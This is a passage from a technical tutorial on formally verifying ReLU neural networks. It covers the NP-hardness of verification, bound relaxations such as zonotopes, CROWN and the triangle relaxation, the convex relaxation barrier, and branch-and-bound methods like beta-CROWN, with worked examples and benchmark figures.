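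The number of stars can double at every unstable neuron, so NNV and nnenum both try faster approximations before they compute exact sets. On the 186 ACAS Xu instances in the 2026 competition, NNV gave 177 correct answers, and nnenum gave 183 correct answers and one incorrect one. Three other tools solved all 186.

### Why no fast method is known

All these algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. This is probably unavoidable, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete.

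The first part shows that every counterexample has a short certificate, meaning extra information that makes it quick to confirm. An activation pattern is enough, because solving one linear program determines whether that pattern contains a counterexample. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but Sälzer and Lange point out that writing it down might take an enormous number of digits. They close this gap with the standard result that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that is short to write down.

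The second part shows that a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT, a problem for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values makes every clause true.

The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP turns such formulas into networks. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. Each input ranges over [0, 1], with 0 for false and 1 for true. Take the formula

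(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r).

A negated variable such as "not p" becomes 1 − p. With the gadgets that Sälzer and Lange use, the first output is

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) − ReLU(p + q − r − 1).

Each ReLU represents one clause. When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, the ReLU outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. So y1 is 1 if every clause is true and lower otherwise. For example, at p = 1, q = 1 and r = 0, the second clause is false and y1 is 0.

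Inputs between 0 and 1 would spoil this. If p, q and r are all 0.5, the three terms of any clause add up to 1.5, so every clause looks true, even in a formula that no choice of values satisfies. The second output detects such inputs. It is the sum, over all the variables, of

0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

For x in [0, 1], this is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. The sum is therefore 0 if every input is 0 or 1, and positive otherwise. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

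Katz and colleagues used a different gadget to exclude intermediate inputs. They intended it to accept only values within a small distance ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange show that it accepts every value from 0 to 1, so this step of the proof fails, although the theorem is correct.

The benchmark contains 100 formulas, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables each. Because the right answers are known in advance, it also tests verifiers for bugs.

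### Shallow networks and other activation functions

The construction needs only one hidden layer, so the problem is hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange also reduce the two outputs to one. They sum |x − 0.5| over all v variables, which two ReLUs per variable can compute, and subtract the clause ReLUs. This output reaches v/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is limited to three values: 0, one fixed positive number and one fixed negative number. It also remains NP-hard for pure ReLU networks in which each neuron has at most two incoming connections with non-zero weights.

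If a class of networks has at most k ReLUs, a verifier has to solve at most 2^k linear programs. For a fixed k this number is constant, so the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the rest of the network.

The method extends to any activation function made of finitely many linear pieces. A certificate then specifies one piece for each neuron instead of one of two sides, and the problem remains in NP. The sigmoid and tanh are curved everywhere and can't be split into linear pieces, so verifiers usually compute bounds on them instead.

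### What hardness means for trained networks

Verification is NP-complete, so no algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, but many instances could still be easy. The networks in the NP-completeness proof encode logic puzzles, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce such networks. Some network designs have their own fast verification algorithms. The competition includes one such family, two-level lattice networks, to compare these algorithms with general-purpose tools.

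ACAS Xu instances can need far fewer splits than the worst case. Each network has 300 ReLUs and therefore 2^300 possible activation patterns, but Reluplex proved property 1 with about 37,000 splits per network. On average, its nested splits went no deeper than 69 for any property. In 2026, the three best tools solved every instance within the 116-second time limit, including those for property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

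Still, trained networks aren't always easy to verify, and a modest change to the specification can make the same network much harder. Katz and colleagues tested the robustness of one ACAS Xu network around five inputs. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at a perturbation radius of 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, at a radius of 0.1. A larger radius usually makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron can double the number of cases.

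The difficulty also depends on how the network is written. Relusplitter, a tool by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network to have more unstable neurons while still computing the same function. This makes the specification harder to prove without changing whether it is true. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard an exact proof will be. The number of neurons that remain unstable after a verifier computes its bounds is usually a better one.

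## Fast bounds from relaxations, and the limit they run into

Verifiers compute their bounds on neurons from a relaxation, a larger and simpler set that contains all the neuron values the network can produce. An upper bound over the relaxation also holds for the network, so the method is sound. But the relaxation also contains points that no input produces, and these can make the bound too loose to prove a true specification. For the small network, the true range is [0, 2] and the specification is still y ≤ 2.5.

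### Intervals

The fastest relaxation stores a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and nothing about how neurons relate to each other. If each input of a linear layer lies within r of a centre c, the outputs lie within |W|·r of W·c + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

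In the small network, z1 and z2 both lie in [−2, 2], so each ReLU outputs a value in [0, 2] and y lies in [0, 4]. An output of 4 would require z1 and z2 to both equal 2, but their sum is 2·x1, which never exceeds 2.

Intervals lose precision even without ReLUs. Suppose one linear layer computes s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2, and the next computes (s + t)/2 and (s − t)/2. Together the two layers return x1 and x2 unchanged, but the intervals grow from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2]. Ten such pairs of layers would make them 1,024 times wider.

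### Zonotopes

A zonotope writes every neuron as a linear expression in the same variables e1 to ek, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]:

c + g1·e1 + … + gk·ek

This expression differs from c by at most |g1| + … + |gk|. Because the neurons share variables, terms can cancel when a later layer adds or subtracts them, and linear layers add no approximation error.

An unstable ReLU is not linear, but its graph lies in a band between two parallel lines. If z is between l and u, then

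λ·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ·z − λ·l, where λ = u/(u − l).

This slope makes the band as narrow as possible, which is the criterion that *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives for choosing it. The verifier takes the middle line of the band and adds a new variable that covers the distance to either edge:

a = λ·z + μ + μ·e_new, where μ = −λ·l/2.

For both ReLUs in the small network, l = −2 and u = 2, so λ and μ are 0.5. With x1 = e1 and x2 = e2:

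- a1 = 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e3
- a2 = 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5 + 0.5·e4
- y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

The e2 terms cancel, and y lies in [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than the 4 from intervals, but the lower bound is looser than the 0 from intervals, because the band includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output. A verifier can run both methods and keep the tighter bound on each side, which gives [0, 3].

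A larger error term gives looser bounds. For the same weights with inputs in [0, 1], Athavale and colleagues obtain [0, 3], using an error term twice as large as necessary. The formula above gives [0, 2.5], and the true range is again [0, 2].

Each unstable neuron adds a variable, so the expressions grow longer with depth. CORA and PyRAT, which both took part in VNN-COMP, use zonotopes as their main relaxation.

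### Substituting backwards

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) also bound each ReLU between two lines, but the lines can have different slopes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that DeepPoly is a restricted version of the polyhedra used to analyze ordinary programs since 1978. DeepPoly limits the number of inequalities to keep them manageable.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it lies below this line. For the lower line, any slope α between 0 and 1 works:

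α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

To compute an upper bound on the output, the verifier then works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLUs, plus a constant.
2. Replace each ReLU with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
3. Replace each z with its definition in terms of the layer before, and add up the coefficients of each neuron.
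4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the signs of the new coefficients, until only inputs remain.

The result is an inequality y ≤ A·x + d. On a box with centre c and radius ε, its right-hand side is at most A·c + ε·(|A1| + … + |An|) + d. A lower bound works the same way with the two lines swapped.

For the small network, the upper line is 0.5·z + 1, and the substitution runs:

y ≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1) = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

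Keeping the expression symbolic until it reaches the inputs lets x2 cancel. If the verifier had inserted the limit 2 for z1 and z2 after the first step, the bound would have been 4, as with intervals.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier first needs bounds for every hidden neuron. It computes them with the same procedure, one layer at a time, and each layer requires a pass back to the inputs. The total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). In one test on an MNIST network, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) found DeepPoly 8 times slower than a zonotope method and 9.5 times slower than intervals.

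### Choosing the lower slope

With the same slope α under both ReLUs, the lower bound for the small network is

y ≥ α·z1 + α·z2 = 2·α·x1 ≥ −2·α.

A slope of 0 gives the exact minimum of 0, a slope of 0.5 gives −1, as with the zonotope, and a slope of 1 gives −2. CROWN and DeepPoly choose the slope separately for each neuron to keep the lower line close to the ReLU. That criterion doesn't favor any slope here, because the area between the line and the ReLU over [−2, 2] is 2 for every slope from 0 to 1.

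The best slope also depends on the specification. Suppose we want to prove y ≥ x1. Substitution gives y − x1 ≥ (2·α − 1)·x1. Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −1, while slope 0.5 gives 0 and completes the proof.

alpha-CROWN, which Kaidi Xu and colleagues published in 2021, treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves the final bound by gradient ascent. For the lower bound on y, the gradient points towards smaller α, so the search moves to 0. For y ≥ x1 it moves to 0.5. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without losing soundness. α,β-CROWN optimises the bounds of the hidden layers and the output together in this way, as Ladner and colleagues describe.

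### Why this suits GPUs

Backward substitution consists almost entirely of matrix multiplication. The coefficients for many outputs form one matrix. Substituting back through a ReLU layer multiplies this matrix by a diagonal matrix of slopes, and substituting back through a linear layer multiplies it by the weights. Graphics processors (GPUs) are built for these operations and can process many specifications in one batch. A simplex solver takes many small steps, each depending on the one before, so it gains much less from parallel hardware.

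Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, found that when the arithmetic is fast enough, the decisions made between multiplications can limit the speed of the analysis. Many coefficients are zero because a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the previous layer. Existing programs locate the non-zero blocks during every analysis. Their system, Scepter, does this once per architecture and generates a program that works for any weights and input region for that architecture.

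Scepter ran DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any of the other DeepPoly programs completed had about 968,000 neurons. Scepter was 5.7 times faster than auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN, on networks that both could handle. Completing the analysis only means that the program computed bounds, which may be too loose to prove anything about a network of this size.

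### The triangle relaxation

The best convex relaxation of a single ReLU combines its upper line with both extreme lower lines:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Two of its sides are the ReLU's graph, and the third joins the graph's ends. The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph. Constrained zonotopes produce the same triangle. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how they add the inequalities a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z to the zonotope's band for each unstable neuron.

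With one triangle per unstable neuron, bounding the output becomes a linear program, the same one an integer solver starts with. For the small network, it gives the bounds [0, 3]. The linear program reaches its maximum of 3 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, where z1 and z2 are both 1. The triangles allow each ReLU to output 1.5 there, but in the real network each ReLU outputs 1, for a total of 2.

The linear program uses both lower inequalities, while backward substitution uses only one line. But by linear programming duality, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if both methods use the same limits for the hidden neurons. alpha-CROWN can therefore get close to that bound without an LP solver.

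### Why the errors grow

The height of the triangle at z = 0 is −l·u/(u − l). For the range [−2, 2] it is 1, and for [−4, 4] it is 2. Loose bounds in early layers therefore make the triangles in later layers taller, which loosens the next bounds. Loose bounds can also make a neuron look unstable when the sign of its input is fixed.

A larger input box has a similar effect. For a box of radius r around (0.6, 0), both ReLUs are always active up to r = 0.3, and the bound is exact. Beyond that, the relaxation gives an upper bound of 0.9 + 3r, while the true maximum is 1.2 + 2r. At r = 0.4 these are 2.1 and 2.0, and the error keeps growing with r.

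The number of inputs matters too. Changing every input by ε can change z by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If a neuron has n inputs and each weight has size 1/√n, this sum is √n. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image it is 28, so even a small change per pixel can leave the sign of z undetermined for many neurons.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues considered every verifier that replaces each activation function with a convex lower limit and a concave upper limit over an interval of inputs, including CROWN, DeepPoly and the zonotope methods. They showed that none of these verifiers can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the best such relaxation for each neuron, which for ReLU is the triangle.

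Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. They replace the equations that define the network with penalties for violating them, then search for the penalties that give the best bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the dual of the exact problem gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation, even though the exact problem contains no relaxation. The theorem also covers sigmoid, tanh and max pooling with non-overlapping windows.

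For the small network, the barrier is 3, so no method in this family can prove y ≤ 2.5 in a single pass. The theorem doesn't cover methods that relax several neurons together or split them into cases.

To measure the effect in practice, Salman and colleagues solved linear programs for the bounds of every hidden neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. They then bounded the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies or that some allowed change can make it misclassify. These are some of the results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had an hour per image, and where it ran out of time it gives only a range:

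| Training | ε | Attack (at least) | Exact solver | Triangle program (at most) | Fast dual method (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| normal | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| for easy verification | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

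In the first row, the triangle program failed on at least 12.9% of the test images for which the exact solver had found a proof. It improved on Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's fast method but left most of the gap to the exact solver. The results in the last row are much better because the training kept the relaxation tight.

A second experiment estimated, for ten images from each dataset, the largest radius without an adversarial example. On MNIST, the radius at which an attack succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. An attack can miss adversarial examples, so the relaxation may not account for the whole gap. But in the table, the exact solver found only slightly more errors than the attack, so the relaxation probably causes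 most of the gap.

Since many networks compute the same function, a different choice of weights might avoid the loss. In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that ReLU networks with nearly exact interval bounds can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But for some convex piecewise linear functions of one variable, no ReLU network has exact interval bounds. Baader and other colleagues showed in 2024 that the triangle relaxation can give exact bounds for more functions of one variable, but not for max(x1, x2), whatever network computes it. For example, the network x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 1 when both inputs are in [0, 1], but the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5.

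### Constraints on several neurons

The triangles bound z1 and z2 separately, so they allow any pair in the square where both lie in [−2, 2]. But z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2, so the sum and difference also stay within [−2, 2]. The possible pairs therefore form a diamond, |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2, which covers only half of the square.

Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, the diamond leads to a constraint on both ReLUs:

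ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) = 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 0.5·(|z1| + |z2|) ≤ 0.5·(z1 + z2) + 1.

Substituting the inputs gives y ≤ x1 + 1 ≤ 2, which is exact. Adding the two separate upper lines gave y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

k-ReLU, which Gagandeep Singh and colleagues introduced in 2019, finds such constraints automatically. It selects groups of k neurons in a layer and bounds the sums and differences of their inputs, which in the small network produces exactly the diamond. It then computes the smallest convex set that contains the possible inputs and outputs of the whole group, and adds its inequalities to the linear program. There are up to 2^k activation patterns in a group, so k has to stay small. PRIMA, published by Mark Niklas Müller and colleagues in 2022, reduces the cost by computing approximate convex sets for many small, overlapping groups. It also handles other activation functions. α,β-CROWN adds cutting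 planes, which are extra inequalities that can involve several neurons, to its fast bounds.

It is also possible to pass the barrier one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relaxes a ReLU together with the linear layer that feeds it, so its inequalities can refer to the individual inputs of that layer. In the small network, x1 is at most 1, which gives

ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2.

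Adding these inequalities proves y ≤ 2. The triangle relaxation misses them because its upper line depends only on the sum z. The paper's fast algorithm, which uses bound propagation, proved more than any method limited by the barrier could.

### Semidefinite programs

Another way to relate neurons to each other is to write the ReLU with a product. The output a = ReLU(z) is the only number that satisfies

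a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a·(a − z) = 0.

The products make the problem nonlinear. A semidefinite program replaces each product with a new variable and requires the matrix of these variables to have no negative eigenvalues. Every matrix of actual products meets this condition, so the relaxation is sound.

For the small network, adding the equations for both ReLUs gives a1² + a2² = a1·z1 + a2·z2. With D = a1 − a2, this becomes

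(y² + D²)/2 = x1·y + x2·D ≤ y + |D|.

Rearranging gives y² − 2·y ≤ 2·|D| − D², and the right-hand side is at most 1. So (y − 1)² ≤ 2, and y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. This bound is also the optimum of the semidefinite program. It proves y ≤ 2.5, which the triangle relaxation could not, but it isn't exact. For other networks the triangle relaxation can be tighter, for example when a layer has only one neuron.

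Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that semidefinite programs require too much computation beyond about 10,000 neurons, while bound propagation scales to millions. They combine the two methods for inputs within a given Euclidean distance of a point. These inputs form a ball, and in n dimensions the corners of the smallest box around it are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

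Their analysis separates two kinds of loss. One comes from enclosing a layer's possible inputs in too large a shape, and the other from drawing poor linear bounds over that shape. With the best slopes, alpha-CROWN's linear bounds over a box are as good as possible, so a better bound requires a better shape. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, used ellipsoids aligned with the axes. The 2026 version also keeps the exact tilted shape that a linear layer makes from the ellipsoid before it. It replaces the eigenvalue condition, which is slow to check, with a stricter one that a GPU can check quickly.

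These are the shares of test images that each method verified on two networks trained on adversarial examples, without splitting into cases:

| Dataset | Euclidean radius | alpha-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | 2026 version | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 0% | 33% | 90.5% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 0.5% | 9% | 39.5% | 63.5% |

On the CIFAR-10 network, the new method took about 25 seconds per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for alpha-CROWN. On networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, the gains over SDP-CROWN were much smaller, between 2 and 11.5 percentage points. Chiu and colleagues report no results for the box-shaped regions that most specifications use, where they regard bound propagation as already highly effective.

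### Using the specification to shrink the input set

A bound that fails to prove a specification can still rule out part of the input set. The zonotope for the small network gave y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4. Any counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 must have e1 above 0.5, because the e3 and e4 terms add at most 1 in total. Since e1 is x1, the verifier only has to search where x1 is between 0.5 and 1.

On this smaller set, z1 and z2 lie in [−0.5, 2], and the upper line for each ReLU is 0.8·z + 0.4. The new bound is y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the specification. Each pass is still subject to the barrier, but the second pass covers a smaller region.

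*Out of the Shadows* (2025) develops this idea for zonotopes, and CORA used it in the 2025 competition. The paper reports significantly fewer splits and results competitive with the five best tools of the previous competition. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) similarly uses linear bounds to shrink the input set and tighten the bounds of hidden layers.

Shrinking works less well when the specification leaves little margin. Proving y ≤ 2.1 takes four rounds instead of one. For y ≤ 2, which is also true, each round only halves the remaining range of x1, so the method never finishes and the verifier has to split the problem into cases.

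## Branch and bound with fast bounds

Case splitting gives exact answers but can produce far too many cases, while bound propagation is fast but often too loose. Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig introduced for integer programming in 1960, combines the two. The verifier first bounds the whole problem. If the bound doesn't prove the specification, the verifier splits the problem into parts and bounds each one. The parts have smaller input ranges or fewer unstable neurons, so their relaxations are usually tighter.

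### The algorithm

*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) first treated existing verifiers as forms of branch and bound, and Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, developed the idea further. For a specification y ≤ c, their algorithm amounts to this:

```
open := [the whole problem]
while open is not empty:
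    P := pick_out(open)              # removes P from the list
    U := an upper bound on y over P
    if U <= c: continue              # P is closed
    run the network on some inputs in P
    if one of them gives y > c: return "falsified" and that input
    add the parts of split(P) to open
return "verified"
```

The parts must together cover the problem they were split from. If the bounds rule out a counterexample in every part, none exists, so the answer is sound regardless of search order or choice of splits.

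Bunel and colleagues' general version finds the optimal value. It tracks the best value found so far and the weakest bound among the open subproblems, and stops when the two nearly agree. A verifier can stop sooner, since it only has to determine whether the maximum exceeds c.

To check y ≤ 2.5 on the small network, the search bounds an unstable ReLU above by the line 0.5·z + 1. A split replaces the ReLU with either 0 or z.

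| Problem | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole square | x1 + 2 | 3 | split on z1 |
| z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1 | 2 | closed |
| z1 ≥ 0 | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | split on z2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2 | closed |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2 | closed |

The search closes three parts instead of checking all four activation patterns, because the side z1 ≤ 0 needed no second split. In a larger network, closing a part that still has 50 unstable neurons rules out up to 2^50 patterns at once.

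If the specification is false, the input where the upper bound is largest is a good one to try. For the specification y ≤ 1.99, the first bound, x1 + 2, is largest along the edge x1 = 1. The true output there is 2, so running the network once on any input from that edge gives a counterexample before any split.

Bunel and colleagues showed that Reluplex and Planet fit the same scheme. Both split on ReLUs. Planet uses the triangle relaxation, while Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the flat limit a ≤ u. For the small network, the flat limit gives a first bound of 4 instead of 3.

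On 188 ACAS Xu problems, Reluplex solved 79.26% within two hours each. Bunel and colleagues' best version solved 98.40% within one hour each, and matched Reluplex's share in about a hundredth of the time. Part of this difference may come from their version's linear-programming solver, which was potentially faster. Planet allows a closer comparison, because one of their versions used the same relaxation and the same kind of split. That version also recomputed the bounds of the hidden neurons after every split, unlike Planet, and solved significantly more problems.

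### Split constraints without a linear program

Bunel and colleagues solved linear programs for every part, which took 1.7 to 2.1 seconds per part on ACAS Xu. A linear program can include a split such as z1 ≥ 0 as one more constraint, but ordinary backward substitution can't, because its last step computes the worst case over the whole input box, including inputs outside the part.

When z1 ≥ 0, the first ReLU outputs z1 and the second outputs at least 0, so y ≥ x1 + x2. Over the square, x1 + x2 can be as low as −2, which is a worse lower bound on y than the 0 available before the split. That minimum occurs at (−1, −1), where z1 is −2, so the split excludes that input.

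Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this problem with Lagrange multipliers. Since z1 is never negative in this part, subtracting β·z1 for any β ≥ 0 still gives a valid lower bound:

y ≥ z1 − β·z1 = (1 − β)·(x1 + x2) ≥ −2·|1 − β|.

With β = 0 the bound is −2, as before. With β = 0.5 it is −1, and with β = 1 it is 0, the exact minimum. Larger values of β loosen the bound again but never make it invalid.

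In a deep network, every split neuron has its own multiplier. When the backward substitution reaches a split neuron's layer, beta-CROWN adds the multiplier to the neuron's coefficient or subtracts it, then continues as usual. Gradient ascent adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes of the lower lines, and Wang and colleagues used 20 steps.

The beta-CROWN paper proves that the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as the linear program with the triangle relaxation and the split constraints, if both use the same bounds for the hidden neurons. beta-CROWN can also optimise the hidden bounds, and its final bound can then be tighter than that linear program's.

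The multipliers also help to detect parts that contain no inputs. Suppose x1 is limited to [−1, −0.1]. Then z1 and z2 can't both be positive, because they add up to 2·x1. A search might still create the part where both are active. Its upper bound, with the same multiplier β for both constraints, is

y ≤ z1 + z2 + β·(z1 + z2) = 2·(1 + β)·x1 ≤ −0.2·(1 + β).

This falls without limit as β grows, so the verifier can close the part. Plain CROWN can't reliably detect such cases, so a complete verifier based on it still needs a linear-programming solver. Wang and colleagues proved that beta-CROWN with ReLU splits is sound and complete without such a solver.

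### How much faster it is

Wang and colleagues tested beta-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 robustness problems for each and a limit of one hour per problem. The networks called Base and Wide have two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and Deep has four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The GPU was an NVIDIA RTX 3090 with 24 gigabytes of memory. These are the average times, with the share of timeouts in brackets:

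| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear program for every part | 2,368 s (36%) | 2,871 s (49%) | 2,751 s (39%) |
| alpha-CROWN, ignoring split constraints | 695 s (17%) | 496 s (9%) | 106 s (1%) |
| beta-CROWN on one CPU core | 249 s (4%) | 178 s (4%) | 47 s (0%) |
| beta-CROWN on the GPU | 118 s (3%) | 78 s (2%) | 5.7 s (0%) |

On average, beta-CROWN on the GPU was between 20 and 480 times faster than the method in the first row. Wang and colleagues took the first two rows from earlier papers, so some of the difference may come from hardware. They also used a better rule for choosing splits than the first method used. But beta-CROWN was much faster on one CPU core too, so the GPU explains only part of the gain.

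The averages also don't show that most searches either finish quickly or time out after an hour. If each timeout counts as a full hour, the three timeouts on Base account for 108 seconds of the 118-second average, and the other 97 problems averaged about 10 seconds.

The gain comes from examining many more parts. On Base, the linear-programming method examined about one part every 2.3 seconds, while beta-CROWN on the GPU examined about 1,760 per second. To reach this speed, Wang and colleagues accepted looser bounds by computing most hidden bounds only once, at the start. On ACAS Xu, however, Bunel and colleagues found that recomputing the bounds was worth the time.

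Each part is still subject to the convex relaxation barrier, but the search as a whole isn't. Another experiment measured how much this matters. It used 200 test images for each of two networks trained on adversarial examples, with a perturbation radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. These are the shares of images that each method verified, and the average time per image:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
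|---|---|---|
| alpha-CROWN, no splits | 14.0% (2.7 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) |
| triangle linear program, no splits | 14.0% (40 s) | 21.5% (977 s) |
| semidefinite program | 43.4% (over 20 h) | 32.8% (over 25 h) |
| PRIMA (constraints on several neurons) | 44.5% (136 s) | 38.0% (344 s) |
| beta-CROWN with splits | 70.5% (21 s) | 46.5% (32 s) |
| upper limit from attacks | 76.5% | 65.0% |

For MNIST, splitting closed most of the gap between the relaxation and the attacks. For CIFAR-10, 18.5% of the images remained undecided.

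### Splitting inputs or neurons

A verifier can also split the box of allowed inputs. This is simple, never creates an empty part, and can tighten the bounds in every layer, whereas a ReLU split may not tighten the bounds in earlier layers. For the small network, cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives upper bounds of 1.33 for the left half and 2.67 for the right. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives 1.8 and 2.4, which proves y ≤ 2.5. The search computes bounds for five problems, the same number as with ReLU splits.

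Cutting first at x2 = 0 instead leaves a bound of 2.67 on both halves, so both need another split and the total rises to at least seven.

Splitting the input ranges works well when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues' best version of branch and bound for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, did this. But with 784 pixels, halving every input range once would create 2^784 boxes, and a few dozen splits would leave most pixels with their full range. For this reason, *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which adds constraints on several neurons to the search, splits only ReLUs.

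Input splitting can also fail to finish when the specification is true but has no margin, as with y ≤ 2. No matter how often the verifier halves the inputs, some box has a corner at (1, 1), where z2 is 0. The second ReLU is unstable in that box, so its upper line lies above zero at the corner and the bound exceeds 2. ReLU splitting proves y ≤ 2 with the same five problems as before, because every closed part had a bound of exactly 2.

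Tools therefore choose the kind of split to suit the problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, PyRAT splits inputs for smaller networks and neurons for larger ReLU networks, while CORA splits both at once.

### Choosing what to split

Ideally, a verifier would compute the bounds for every possible split and choose the split with the best bounds. This method, called strong branching in integer programming, is too slow for networks with thousands of unstable neurons, so verifiers estimate the effect of each split instead.

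To choose where to split the input domain, Bunel and colleagues tried cutting each coordinate in turn, bounded both halves with a fast method, and chose the cut whose worse half had the best bound. In the small network, this rule rates the cuts at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0 equally because the worse half has a bound of 2.67 either way, although only the first cut closes a half. Bunel and colleagues mention using the better half's bound or the product of both bounds instead.

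Their rule for ReLUs, called BaBSR, scores all the neurons in one backward pass. Apart from a term for the neuron's bias, the score is

w·(−l·u)/(u − l),

where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input and w is its coefficient in the backward substitution, if the neuron uses its upper line. The fraction is the height of the triangle at z = 0, so the score estimates how much the neuron's relaxation loosens the final bound. In the small network it is 1 for both neurons, and the verifier can split either first.

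The score ignores how a split changes the rest of the calculation. Filtered smart branching, from *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), uses scores of this kind only to make a shortlist:

1. Give every unstable neuron two scores, one of which favours splits that improve both parts.
2. Keep the neuron with the highest value of each score in every layer, which leaves at most two per layer.
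3. Compute fast bounds for both parts of each remaining split.
4. Choose the split whose worse part has the best bound.

Another approach is to train a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Wang and colleagues collected results on the Base network for all three rules, combined with the same bounding method:

| Rule | Average time | Average number of parts | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
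| BaBSR | 808 s | 195,480 | 20% |
| learned rule | 662 s | 67,938 | 16% |
| filtered smart branching | 309 s | 38,239 | 7% |

These figures come from different reports, so the times are only roughly comparable. But filtered smart branching needed the fewest parts, and it requires no training. It also cut beta-CROWN's average time on Base from 226 seconds with BaBSR to 118 seconds.

### Learning from closed parts

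A plain search may have to repeat the same argument many times. For example, 40 separate copies of the small network, each with its own two inputs, form a network with only 80 ReLUs. The specification that their outputs add up to at most 100 is true, since the total never exceeds 80, but the first bound is 40·3 = 120. Each copy has to go through the splits in the first table before its bound falls from 3 to 2, so the verifier must split 20 copies to bring the total bound down to 100. Each copy split this way triples the number of parts, so the search ends with 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, closed parts.

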